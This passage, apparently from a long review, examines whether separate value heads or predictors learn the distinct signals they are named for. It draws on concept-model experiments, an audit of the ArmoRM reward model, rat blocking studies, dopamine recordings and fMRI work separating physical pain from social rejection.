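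Träuble and colleagues also tested a remedy that needed no labels. They trained networks on pairs of images that differed in a single property, without telling the networks which one. The networks separated the properties much better, and often perfectly, even though the properties were still correlated across these pairs. The researchers mention neighbouring video frames as a source of such pairs. Consecutive moments in an agent's life could provide similar pairs, for example when a scolding begins while the pain of an injury stays the same.

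*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method for networks that are already trained. The method finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to each concept, then adjusts the directions for correlated concepts until they are at right angles. The paper reports that one concept can then be added to an image or removed from it without affecting the others. For value heads, right angles would be weak evidence of separation, as the ArmoRM example below shows.

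### Named concepts that always occur together

The closest supervised counterpart to value heads is the concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named features of an image, such as "yellow belly", and then uses those features to classify the image. Each feature output learns from its own label, and the outputs usually share their earlier layers. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested whether such outputs respond to the features they are named after.

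Named outputs often don't depend on the feature they are named after. When the bill was removed from one photograph of a bird, the network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. In German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 from a sign barely changed the output for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both.

Heidemann and colleagues controlled the correlation by generating images with two to four objects of six possible shapes. They trained networks on sets of images with different correlations between two of the shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces), then tested them on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. The torus output stayed accurate throughout. The icosphere output became less accurate once the correlation reached about 0.9, and with less training data it began to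 decline at lower correlations. This agrees with the theory for cues that nearly coincide.

They also trained networks on each of the 15 possible pairs with a correlation of 1, so that the two shapes had identical labels. Here are four of the pairs:

| Shapes with identical labels | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
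| Cone, cube | 99.8% | 45.1% | 144.9% |
| Cone, icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
| Sphere, icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% |

For all 15 pairs, the two accuracies add up to between 142.6% and 146.2%. Two outputs that learn from identical labels have nothing to distinguish them, so they give the same answer. When a test image contains only one of the two shapes, that answer is right for one output and wrong for the other. So the two accuracies can add up to at most 100% plus the share of images that contain both shapes or neither. That share is 44% if images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common.

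The data thus fix the total error, and the learner determines only how the two outputs divide it. With the torus and the icosphere, both outputs detect a torus. With the sphere and the icosphere, 72% is about what each output would score if both responded to either shape. The linear theory gave an equal split for cues of equal size, but the shape networks often favoured one shape heavily, perhaps because it was easier to recognise. Accuracy for the torus stayed above 99% with four of the five shapes it was paired with. This suggests that if an agent's injuries are more conspicuous than its scoldings, both value heads may end up responding mainly to injuries.

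When two outputs have correlated labels, a third output can also become less accurate. When the cone and the cube had identical labels, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 80.7%, although its labels were uncorrelated with theirs. A network that relies on cones may never learn what a cube looks like and may then mistake cubes for cylinders. Similarly, a hunger head could become less accurate if the trunk has not learned to separate pain from disapproval.

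*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proves that strong correlation makes this kind of substitution possible. If red fruit in the training images is nearly always round, a predictor of "circular fruit" can achieve low error by checking only for red fruit. Substitution can also improve accuracy. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes networks that recognise coloured digits more accurately when colour and number are correlated, because they can use the colour as a second clue to the number. A designer who chooses networks by their accuracy on ordinary data will therefore tend to choose ones that use such clues.

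Heidemann and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two correlated concepts. They call the first results promising. Separate networks remove the interference in the trunk, but the extra weight can help only if the training data include some images with one concept and not the other, which is impossible at a correlation of 1.

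Concept networks have a related fault called leakage, in which an output carries more information than its name implies because a later part of the network can use it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a problem for interpretability. Training does not reward leakage in Byrnes's heads, because each head learns only from its own signal. It would if a designer also trained the heads to make the total more accurate. For example, the pain head could start to correct the hunger head's mistakes.

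### Nineteen named heads in a reward model

ArmoRM is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers to help train it. It has 19 heads with names such as "helpfulness" and "safety", and combines their outputs using weights that depend on the user's request. In 2026 a single author audited these heads and published the results in a forum post, so they deserve less confidence than results from a reviewed and replicated study.

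In the first of the audit's four parts, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had correlations above 0.7 on 1,600 answers, including 0.94 for helpfulness and correctness. In the second, simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity whether each head's score was above its median, with at least 74% accuracy. This was expected, because each head is itself a linear function of that activity. In the third, the heads' weight vectors were almost at right angles to one another, so the author attributed most of the correlation to the trunk.

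The last part compared the heads with human judgements. On a mixed set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, only the readability head predicted the preferred answer well enough to pass the author's test. On two more structured sets, 17 of the 19 heads passed on one and 18 on the other. The author also built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality. The verbosity head chose correctly in 95% of the pairs that differed in verbosity, up from 39% on the mixed set. But on 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, less often than the heads for safety, harmlessness, instruction-following and engagement, which were right 71% or 72% of the time.

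The author's requirement that heads be independent for a decomposition to be meaningful is too strict, because accurate heads for correlated qualities should be correlated. In the example where the trunk's two units carry half the sum and half the difference of the cues, the pain head's weights on those units are (1, 1) and the disapproval head's are (1, −1). The two sets of weights are at right angles and both heads are perfect, yet their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. So we can't tell whether a label is correct from correlated outputs or from weights at right angles.

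The pairs that differ in one quality are more informative. On these pairs, some heads that looked useless on mixed data tracked their own quality well. But the helpfulness result may mean that other heads also respond to helpfulness, or that human raters didn't fully isolate helpfulness when they scored the answers. A lead of four or five points on 200 pairs could also be partly chance.

### What carries over to value heads

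None of these experiments trained value heads on correlated innate signals and then tested each head when the signals occurred separately. The shape networks come closest, showing that outputs can end up detecting the same thing even when their labels are correct and recorded separately. The same should be true of value heads on a shared trunk if their signals always occur together. It is less certain how often this would happen in an agent that acts and learns over a long life, because value heads differ from concept outputs in two important ways.

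Value heads predict the future, which can make their targets more alike than the signals themselves. Suppose that every fall brings pain and then, one step later, a scolding, and that nothing else causes either. Pain and disapproval never arrive at the same step, but with γ = 0.9, the disapproval forecast is exactly 0.9 times the pain forecast at every step before the pain arrives. Until then, a single trunk unit that registers an approaching fall can serve both heads perfectly. The forecasts diverge only in the short interval after the pain and before the scolding. A small trunk gains little from representing that interval accurately, but the interval recurs after every fall, so a larger trunk can learn the difference from repeated examples.

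The other difference is that an agent partly chooses its own training data, whereas someone else chooses the images for a concept network. The earlier agent's heads both put a weight of 0.5 on injury and 0.5 on scolding, and its drive weights are −1 for pain and −3 for disapproval. It therefore values an injury alone at −2 instead of the true −1, and a scolding alone at −2 instead of the true −3. If it can avoid the injury by taking an action valued at −1.5, it does so, and it never learns that the injury would have brought no disapproval.

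If the agent can avoid the scolding by taking a penalty of 2.5, it accepts the scolding instead. It then receives more disapproval than it expected and no pain, and both heads correct their weights on scolding. If it also keeps having ordinary days with both cues, the two kinds of experience together determine the weights on injury as well. The agent is therefore likely to correct a misattribution that makes a plan look better than it is, while one that makes a plan look worse can last indefinitely. If the heads share a trunk, the correction also requires the trunk to distinguish injury from scolding, or to learn to do so from the new experience.

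## Animal experiments: do predictors of different signals learn separately?

Rats are born with the signals they learn from, unlike artificial networks, whose signals are chosen by a designer. Nobody can read a rat's value heads directly, or even be sure that it has any, so psychologists present a cue and work out from the rat's behaviour what it has learned to expect.

### Blocking

Many of the relevant experiments build on an effect called blocking. An experimenter sounds a tone before each food pellet until a rat goes to the food tray whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then turns on a light with each tone, and the pellet follows as before. The light now precedes food as reliably as the tone does, but the rat largely ignores the light when it appears alone.

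The usual explanation comes from Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model, in which all the cues present share a single error. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of the brain's teaching signals, calls this shared error a "summed-error term". On each trial, the error is the size of the outcome minus the sum of the weights of the cues present, as in a linear value head with γ = 0. If the tone already has a weight of 1 and the pellet has a size of 1, the error is zero and the light's weight stays at zero.

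Rescorla (1999), in *Learning about qualitatively different outcomes during a blocking procedure*, demonstrated blocking in 16 rats. To rule out the possibility that any second cue distracts a rat from a new one, he first showed each rat two lights, A and B, and gave pellets only after A. He then played sound X with A and sound Y with B, and gave pellets after both pairs. The rats went to the food tray much less during X than during Y. Since both sounds came with a light, A's link with food must have caused the difference.

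### Testing for a shared error

To test whether different outcomes have separate predictors, the experimenter has to change the outcome when adding X to A. The new outcome must be of the same affective kind, such as a second unpleasant event. If A still blocks learning about X, the effect is called transreinforcer blocking.

Suppose a rat has learned that cue A fully predicts a loud noise, and then A and a second cue, X, together precede an electric shock. The noise and the shock each have an unpleasantness of 1. If the rat has a single prediction error for all unpleasantness, A already predicts the shock's full unpleasantness, so the rat learns nothing about X. If the rat has a separate shock head, both cues start with a weight of 0 in it. The shock then produces an error of 1, and the weights of A and X rise together until each reaches 0.5.

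The noise head also learns during this test, so the test is less clean than it looks. The head still predicts a noise that no longer occurs, so its weight on A falls from 1 to 0.5 and its weight on X from 0 to −0.5.

| | Weight on A before the change | Weight on A afterwards | Weight on X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared head | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate noise head | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate shock head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
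| Sum of the separate heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the rat's fear depends on the sum of its heads' forecasts, the rat will be no more afraid of X than a rat with a single shared error. This is true of all such experiments, because the forecasts of linear heads with equal step sizes always add up to what one head would have learned from the total. A general response such as fear therefore distinguishes the two hypotheses only if a negative forecast of noise has no effect, so that X's forecasts count as 0.5 for shock and 0 for noise. Otherwise, the experimenter needs a test that shows which outcome the rat expects.

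### What rats learn when the outcome changes

Bakal, Johnson and Rescorla ran nearly this experiment in 1974, with a klaxon as the loud noise. *Unblocking with Qualitative Change of Unconditioned Stimulus* (Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller, 1997) reports that the animals learned about X when the outcome changed from klaxon to shock, but not when it changed from shock to klaxon. Bakal and colleagues thought this was because the klaxon was milder than the shock.

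A single shared error produces this asymmetry. If the klaxon has a size of 0.6 and the shock a size of 1, a cue that predicts the klaxon leaves an error of 0.4 when the shock arrives, and X ends up with a weight of 0.2. If the cue predicts the shock and the klaxon arrives, the error is −0.4 and X ends up at −0.2. But Blaisdell and colleagues point out that the experiment never varied intensity within the same kind of outcome, so it can't show that intensity is all that matters.

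Blaisdell and colleagues used two outcomes that an earlier study had found equally frightening. In 48 rats, a tone or a series of clicks preceded 15 foot shocks. The same sound or a new one then occurred once with a flashing light, followed by either another shock or 30 seconds in ice water. The researchers measured fear of the light by how much it stopped the rats from pressing a lever for water. When the outcome was shock in both stages, the familiar sound reduced learning about the light, an effect called blocking. When the outcome changed to ice water, there was no reliable sign of blocking.

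This result favours separate predictors, but two details weaken the evidence. Among the rats that heard a new sound, those that fell into ice water tended to fear the light less than those that received a shock. The blocking effect may therefore have disappeared partly because the comparison group learned less. The difference between the two groups that heard the familiar sound was also just short of statistical significance.

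Experiments with food mostly gave the opposite result. When Rescorla switched the outcome between pellets and sugar solution, the rats still went to the tray much less during X than during Y. Two other teams had found the same with food and water, and with sugar and chow.

Rescorla then checked whether rats had learned something that their visits to the tray didn't show. He taught another 16 rats to press a lever for one of the two foods and pull a chain for the other. A cue that makes a rat expect pellets also makes it work harder at whatever has earned pellets, so the choice between lever and chain shows which food the rat expects. He next trained two sounds, each together with a light that already predicted one of the foods. One sound and its light were followed by the food that light predicted, while the second sound and its light were followed by the food that light didn't predict.

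The rats visited the tray 8.1 times a minute during the sound with the unchanged food and 6.9 times during the sound with the changed food, compared with 4.3 times beforehand. The difference between the sounds was not reliable. But only the sound with the changed food made the rats favour the action that had earned that food. Another experiment, in which rats poked their noses into a hole for food, gave the same pattern. Rescorla cautions that tray visits and lever presses may not be equally sensitive to learning. Even so, the rats had clearly learned something about the particular food.

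Separate heads could explain these results without any shared channel. Suppose a light alone brings sugar, while the light and a sound together bring pellets. The pellet head learns a weight of 0 for the light and 1 for the sound, and the sugar head learns 1 for the light and −1 for the sound. The sound's two weights sum to 0, so it doesn't draw the rat to the tray, but it does make the rat expect pellets. But because its sugar weight is negative, the sound should also discourage the rat from working for sugar. In the nose-poking experiment, the sound paired with the changed food increased both lever pressing and chain pulling, although by different amounts. General excitement could have hidden the expected decrease.

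### Signals of safety

The case for a shared channel is stronger if that channel can link pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (Laurent, Westbrook and Balleine, 2022) tested whether a signal that no shock is coming can block learning about food. The researchers taught animals that a cue meant no shock was coming by presenting it five seconds after each shock, when the danger had passed.

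In the first experiment, eight rats learned that one cue came before shocks (the danger signal) and another came after them (the safety signal). Each signal then appeared with a new cue, and food followed both pairs. Later, the rats went to the food tray more for the new cue that had accompanied the danger signal than for the one that had accompanied the safety signal.

A second experiment, with two groups of eight, added a neutral cue for comparison. Rats learned less about a new cue when it appeared with the safety signal than when it appeared with the neutral cue, and more when it appeared with the danger signal. A single error on a scale from bad to good explains both effects. If food and the relief of safety each have a value of 1, food after the safety signal leaves no error to learn from. The danger signal has a value of −1, so food after it causes an error of 2, twice the error after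 a neutral cue.

But separate linear heads would produce the same behaviour. The safety signal has a weight of −1 in the shock head. When it appears with a new cue and no shock follows, the forecast of −1 is too low, so the shock head raises both weights and the new cue becomes slightly frightening. This fear cancels the effect of the cue's new link with food. The researchers recorded tray visits but not fear in the final test, so the results can't rule out this explanation.

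The accounts can now be compared. The last three columns give the prediction of each account for the added cue:

| Change of outcome and measure | Did animals learn about the added cue? | One shared error | Separate heads, negative forecasts allowed | Separate heads, no forecast below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaxon to shock, fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shock to klaxon, fear | No | No | No | Yes |
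| Between pellets and sugar, tray visits | Little | No | No | Yes |
| Between pellets and sugar, lever or chain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shock to ice water, fear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Safety to food, tray visits | Less than usual | Less than usual | Less than usual | As usual |

No account fits every result. A single shared prediction error can't explain why rats learn which food is coming. Separate value heads that can predict negative values explain everything except the ice-water result, for which the evidence is weakest.

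Many researchers prefer a combined view, going back to the physiologist Jerzy Konorski, in which cues form links both with an outcome's general pleasantness or unpleasantness and with its sensory features. Rescorla suggests that visits to the tray depend on the general link, while the choice between lever and chain depends on the sensory link. This view also fits the ice-water result if fear depends partly on the sensory link. But it can fit so many results because researchers can decide after seeing them which link drives which response. Laurent and colleagues leave open whether there is one common scale or several specific systems that influence one another.

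So the blocking experiments provide good evidence for outcome-specific predictors, but they only suggest a shared channel beside them. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats and found that they fire more when a reward is unexpectedly large and also when its flavour changes unexpectedly. Dopamine neurons are thought to supply the brain's prediction errors, so the brain's teaching signal seems to include more than overall value, which fits with outcome-specific predictors. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* summarises earlier experiments in which a change of flavour was enough to make rats spend more time at the food cup in response to an added cue, contrary to what Rescorla found for tray visits.

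Byrnes's design would also produce a mixed pattern like this, because its policy learns from the total error. If cue A already predicts disapproval of 1, and A and X are then followed by pain of 1 instead, the pain and disapproval errors cancel when the drive weights are equal. The policy then learns nothing, but the pain head learns a weight of 0.5 for X. An observer could see this only by reading the separate heads, because a general channel for unpleasantness would show no change.

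### The first good predictor stays

Byrnes links blocking to what he calls the "Finders Keepers" character of learning. Once a head predicts its signal accurately, it has no error left to learn from, so it tends to keep the first good predictor it learns over equally good alternatives, though a better one will replace it.

Because of this, whether a value head's name fits what it has learned can depend on the order of the agent's experiences. Suppose an agent is at first scolded only when it is ill and in pain, so its pain head puts a weight of 1 on scolding. Injuries and scoldings then start to occur together, always followed by pain of 1. The pain head already predicts this pain correctly from the scolding, so it never learns about injuries. If the agent had first had injuries without being scolded, its pain head would have put the weight on injury and kept it there. Both pain heads would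 be accurate as long as injuries and scoldings occurred together, but only the second would predict pain from an injury alone.

### Restricting what each head can sense

Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the brain's wiring may explain this. The predictor of nausea might receive information about tastes but not about sights and sounds, while the predictor of freezing might receive information about sights and sounds but not about tastes.

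Such restrictions could solve the problem of cues that always occur together. Suppose a rat always encounters a certain taste and a certain sound together, followed by both nausea and shock, each of size 1. Heads that received both cues would become identical, like the earlier pain and disapproval heads. If the nausea head receives only the taste and the shock head only the sound, each learns a single weight of 1, so the heads differ even though the rat never encountered the cues separately.

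The restriction can also be wrong. Suppose the sound comes from a machine that shakes the cage and makes the rat sick, while the taste is harmless. The nausea head can't use the sound, so it learns to predict nausea from the taste. This error remains even if one cue sometimes occurs without the other. For example, if the cues are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, and nausea equals the sound cue, the head's weight on the taste settles at 0.9 when it should be 0. A head with both cues would learn the correct weights from the same experience. The error is the omitted-variable bias described earlier, because the restriction hides the sound from the nausea head.

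Timing can also restrict what a head learns about. Byrnes notes that nausea makes an animal avoid what it tasted a few hours earlier, rather than seconds or days earlier, which makes sense because bad food usually takes a few hours to cause sickness. If a shock and nausea arrived at the same moment, a shock head could learn about events a few seconds earlier while a nausea head learned about events a few hours earlier. So signals that always coincide could still have separate predictors if their causes act at different delays.

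Pain and social disapproval are harder to separate in this way, because an angry voice may be followed by a blow. If a designer gave the pain head only information from the body and the disapproval head only faces and voices, the pain head would fail to predict some pain that the agent could have avoided. Restricting inputs therefore suits short-range predictions about the body better than the long-range forecasts that a value head has to make. Byrnes mentions that narrower inputs can speed up learning, and that a more accurate predictor isn't always better for the system as a whole.

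### Changing one need at a time

An experimenter can also change how much the animal wants one of the outcomes, instead of separating the cues. Robinson and Berridge did this with salt in a 2013 experiment that *Reward Bases* describes and models. One lever came out before the rats received a pleasant sugar solution, and another before an extremely salty one. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever.

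The experimenters then injected the rats with substances that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition these rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in their new state. If they had stored only how unpleasant the lever's outcome was, they would have kept avoiding it, so they must have stored something about the salt itself.

In *Reward Bases*, the rat has a salt head that forecasts the amount of salt. The injection doesn't change this forecast, but it changes the drive weight from negative to positive, so the same lever becomes attractive. The head is therefore accurately labelled "salt" rather than "unpleasant taste". However, *Reward Bases* assumes that rats have a built-in salt head. A rat without one could behave the same way by remembering which lever brought salt and thinking ahead, and the paper accepts that animals may also plan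 like this.

Outcome devaluation is a similar test, in which an animal eats one food until it has had enough. In the earlier experiment with food and sugar levers, researchers also measured dopamine in part of the rats' brains. On the first trial after a rat had eaten its fill of one reward, the lever for that reward caused a smaller dopamine response than the other lever. The rat hadn't yet received the reward from the lever again, so ordinary TD learning with a single value couldn't have produced the change.

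These experiments show that animals can distinguish outcomes that have different cues, but not what happens when the cues occur together. If the salt and sugar levers had always come out together, followed by both solutions, each head would have split its forecast equally between the levers. A lack of salt would then have made both levers more attractive by the same amount.

Changing needs also affect the forecasts indirectly, through the animal's behaviour. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) simulated an agent that takes two steps to obtain different amounts of two juices, while its priorities keep switching between them. When the heads learned the consequences of the agent's current behaviour, as they do in the basic version of *Reward Bases*, the learned value of one juice deteriorated while the agent pursued the other. The neighbour's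 logs posed a similar problem, because one drive shaped the behaviour that another drive's head had to predict, but here the agent's priorities also change over time.

Mahajan and Seymour kept the values stable by calculating each head's values as if the agent acted to get that head's juice, with a penalty for departing from a default policy. They guarantee an optimal result if the agent combines both the rewards and the values through a weighted softmax, a smooth version of the maximum. An observer could then no longer read each drive's contribution as m_i V_i, because a softmax isn't a simple sum. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they expect differences between the methods mainly in tasks with at least two steps.

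### When one innate signal changes another

So far, we have assumed that an injury causes the same amount of pain whether or not the agent is hungry. This may not be true of animals. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, a review, discusses neurons in the hypothalamus that promote eating. These neurons produce a substance called AgRP, and the review reports that injecting it into the brain reduces nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli. The review suggests that hunger makes animals put feeding ahead of less urgent needs.

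Suppose an injury causes pain of 1 in a well-fed agent and 0.6 in a hungry one. A pain head needs information about hunger to predict this correctly. If hunger never causes pain on its own, a linear head can't represent the relationship exactly, because hunger changes pain only when there is an injury. A more flexible head would respond to both injury and hunger. This wouldn't be a misattribution, because hunger affects how much pain the injury causes. An observer who assumed that a sound pain head should ignore hunger would wrongly reject this one.

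Pain also affects eating. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) studied mouse neurons that respond to harmful stimuli and connect to the hypothalamus. Activating these neurons made the mice eat less often and reduced their willingness to work for food.

One way to model this is to let pain lower the drive weight on food. The weighted sum can then misjudge future outcomes, because it applies current weights to them. Suppose an agent considers climbing a tree, which would cause pain of 2 and provide food of 5. With current weights of −1 for pain and 1 for food, and no discounting of future outcomes, the total is 3. But if pain reduces the weight on food to 0.2 by the time the agent eats, the food will be worth only 1 and the total will be −1. The agent would therefore choose a plan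 that it later finds unrewarding, even if both heads accurately predicted the amounts of pain and food.

### Dopamine neurons that respond to mixtures

If the brain has separate value heads, each should receive its own prediction error. *Reward Bases* tested this with existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. The monkey saw one of five pictures, each predicting a certain amount of juice or banana. A single error signal would make all the neurons respond according to how much the monkey liked the predicted reward, whatever its type.

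In seven of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended on the type of reward. At the threshold the researchers used, chance would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the reward types produced seven or more. One neuron responded strongly to the amount of juice but fired below its normal rate after the picture for the larger amount of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Across the neurons, responses to the largest amounts of juice and banana were almost uncorrelated.

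The researchers found that a model based on value and reward type explained the data more simply than the neurons preferring certain pictures. They call their evidence preliminary because it comes from so few neurons in one animal. Most of the neurons seemed to carry different mixtures of the juice and banana errors, so the evidence doesn't suggest that each neuron is dedicated to one reward.

The researchers used a simulation to test whether a brain could learn from such mixtures. Simulated dopamine neurons combined the errors in random proportions and sent the combined signals through random connections to the neurons that store values. The network learned to produce nearly the right total when only juice or only banana was valuable. During training, its connections adjusted so that the random teaching signals became useful.

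But the neurons that stored the values also learned mixtures, so none of them could be labelled "juice" or "banana" with confidence. An observer would have to unmix their outputs, which is possible only if the mixtures differ enough, as explained earlier for mixed channels. The simulation also had favourable conditions, because each picture predicted only one type of reward and the two drive weights varied at random. It doesn't show that the network would separate rewards that usually arrived together.

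A newer study, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, imaged a larger number of individual dopamine neurons in mice that were short of food or water on alternate days. Many neurons responded to both the food cue and the water cue. In hungry mice, however, the peak response to the food cue averaged 1.48 standard deviations across 84 neurons, compared with 0.51 for the water cue. These neurons seem to respond broadly, with current needs making some responses stronger. If so, the same neuron might look like a food neuron one day and a water neuron the next.

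### Learning mainly when in need

*Reward Bases* includes a version in which needs affect learning as well as choice. The paper cites an experiment in which fish preferred a stimulus they had first met when hungry to an equally palatable one they had met when full. In another study, researchers trained animals while they were full, using a cue that predicted food. In later tests, the animals' dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing.

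*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* provides further evidence that hunger can change the error signal. Activating hunger neurons in mice increased the dopamine response to food but not to a plastic tube. The response to a new chocolate-flavoured food was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience of it.

In this version of the model, each head's error is multiplied by its drive weight m_i. The learning rule multiplies by m_i again, so the change in the forecast is

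α m_i² × error_i

where α is the step size. If the weight on food is 1 when an agent is hungry and 0.2 when it is full, the food head learns 25 times as fast from the same error when hungry. This could save effort, because an animal has less reason to learn about food it doesn't need.

It could also make the food head's label less reliable. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the learning rule. In A w_i = b_i, the averages in both A and b_i must now be weighted by m_i², so heads with the same cues no longer share the same A. A head whose drive weight varies learns mostly when the need is strong, which may also be when other signals cluster.

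Suppose an agent is hungry on half its days and full on the rest. The smell of cooking predicts food, and scolding doesn't. When the agent is hungry, it begs in the kitchen and people scold it, so the two cues have a correlation of 0.9. On full days they are uncorrelated. If the food head learned equally from every day, it would learn the sum of its weights on smell and scolding about 2.6 times as fast as their difference. With the need-scaled rule, it learns the sum about 14 times as fast. For a long time, it would forecast food well on hungry days while giving scolding much of the weight that belongs to the smell.

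With enough experience, the food head would still learn the right weights if the relationship between cues and food were the same on all days. But if the drive weight fell to zero when the agent was full, the head would learn nothing on those days. If smell and scolding always coincided on hungry days, the episodes the head learned from could never determine the correct weights, even though on full days the agent regularly smelled cooking without being scolded.

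Clustering can also have the opposite effect. If the cues occur separately mainly when the agent is hungry, the need-scaled rule gives extra weight to the most informative days. The pain head, if its drive weight stays constant, learns equally from all days. Two heads in the same agent, with the same cues and history, can therefore differ in how well their names describe what they predict.

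## Human brain imaging: telling physical pain from social rejection

Unlike rats, people can report what they feel, so researchers can compare a brain reading with the feeling it is supposed to measure. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have argued about whether the brain represents physical pain and social rejection in the same way. They have trained separate predictors for the two states and tested whether each one measures the state it is named for.

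Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. These changes follow the activity of nerve cells. A trained activity pattern gives each voxel a weight so that the weighted sum predicts, for example, a person's pain rating, much as a linear value head weights its cues.

### Overlapping activity

Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003), in *Does Rejection Hurt?*, scanned people while they played a ball-tossing computer game. The participants, 13 college students according to Scientific American, believed they were playing with two people in other scanners, but a program controlled both players. In the first scan the participants only watched, supposedly because of a technical fault. They played in the second scan, and in the third the other players stopped throwing to them after seven throws.

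The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active during exclusion than during inclusion. The difference was larger in people who reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.88 at one spot. With so few people, the strongest of many correlations is probably an overestimate. Earlier studies had linked the region to the unpleasantness of pain, so Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain share a neural basis.

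Nobody in the experiment felt physical pain, so the comparison relied on other researchers' studies. The region was also more active when participants only watched than when they played. The researchers took this to mean that the appearance of exclusion is enough to activate it, but frustration at the technical fault might also activate it.

Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, compared physical pain and social rejection in the same 40 people, who had all recently been through an unwanted break-up. On some trials, participants looked at a photograph of their ex-partner and thought about being rejected, or looked at one of a friend. On others, they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. Rejection activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which support the sensory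 side of pain rather than its unpleasantness.

Kross and colleagues then checked these locations against a database of more than 500 published studies. At the location with the highest positive predictive value for physical pain, 88% of the studies with activity were about pain. But this figure depends on what researchers have chosen to study. If a database held 88 studies of pain and 12 of rejection, a region that responded in all of them would also have a positive predictive value of 88% for pain.

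### Why the overlap settled little

Two states can activate the same region equally and still produce different patterns within it. Suppose a region has four voxels, whose activity rises as follows:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejection | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both states activate all four voxels, and their average activity is identical. But weights of (1, 1, −1, −1) give 4 for pain and 0 for rejection, and weights of (1, −1, 1, −1) give the reverse. A study of average activity would find complete overlap, even though an observer could use these weights to tell the states apart perfectly.

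This is plausible for the anterior cingulate. *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) points out that this region contains some neurons that respond specifically to harmful stimuli and others that respond to expected rewards or mental demands. *Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion* (2018) adds that researchers have linked the wider medial frontal cortex to many psychological states, so activity there can't identify any one of them.

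### A pattern trained to detect pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, trained a pattern of brain activity to predict ratings of heat pain and tested it on other states, in four studies of 114 people in total. In the first, 20 people rated warmth and three levels of painful heat. The pattern's predictions for people it hadn't been trained on correlated at 0.74 with their ratings. In a second group of 33 people, scanned on a different machine, it distinguished painful from painless heat with 93% sensitivity and specificity.

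For the third study, the researchers applied the pattern to the 40 people with recent break-ups. They kept the threshold from the first study, above which a response counts as pain:

| Condition | People whose response counted as pain |
|---|---|
| Painful heat | 85% |
| Photograph of ex-partner | 27% |
| Harmless warmth | 22% |
| Photograph of friend | 12% |

A fixed threshold would therefore have classified about a quarter of the rejected people as being in physical pain. The pattern did better in a forced-choice test, which picks whichever of two conditions produced the higher response in the same person, and so removes differences between people in their overall level of response. The response to painful heat was higher than the response to the ex-partner's photograph in 95% of people. The same test distinguished the ex-partner from the friend 56% of the time, no better than chance.

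The researchers repeated the test inside single regions that both pain and rejection activated, such as the anterior cingulate. The pattern still distinguished pain from warmth and rejection with an average accuracy of 78%, so its success didn't depend only on comparing areas that process touch with areas that process images. It distinguished images of an ex-partner from images of a friend with only 58% accuracy.

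A low response to rejection doesn't prove that rejection and physical pain are separate states, because rejection might be a milder form of the same state. People reported similar levels of negative feeling in both conditions, which counts against that explanation, but ratings of such different experiences are hard to compare.

### Testing each pattern on the other state

Woo and colleagues removed much of this doubt by training a second pattern to detect rejection. They used the same task with 60 people, including the 40 from the earlier studies, and analysed scans from 59 of them. Each pattern then had to choose between pairs of conditions in people it hadn't been trained on:

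| Pattern | Painful heat or warmth | Ex-partner or friend | Painful heat or ex-partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 92% | 59% | 100% |
| Rejection | 59% | 80% | 88% |

Each pattern scored 59% on the other state, which isn't reliably different from chance. Suppose both patterns measured salience, meaning how strongly something grabs attention. The pain pattern's poor score on the photographs would then imply that rejection was less salient than heat, but the rejection pattern's poor score on heat would imply the opposite. So the two patterns can't both measure salience, or any other single quantity. Showing this required testing both patterns, because a difference in salience could explain either poor score alone.

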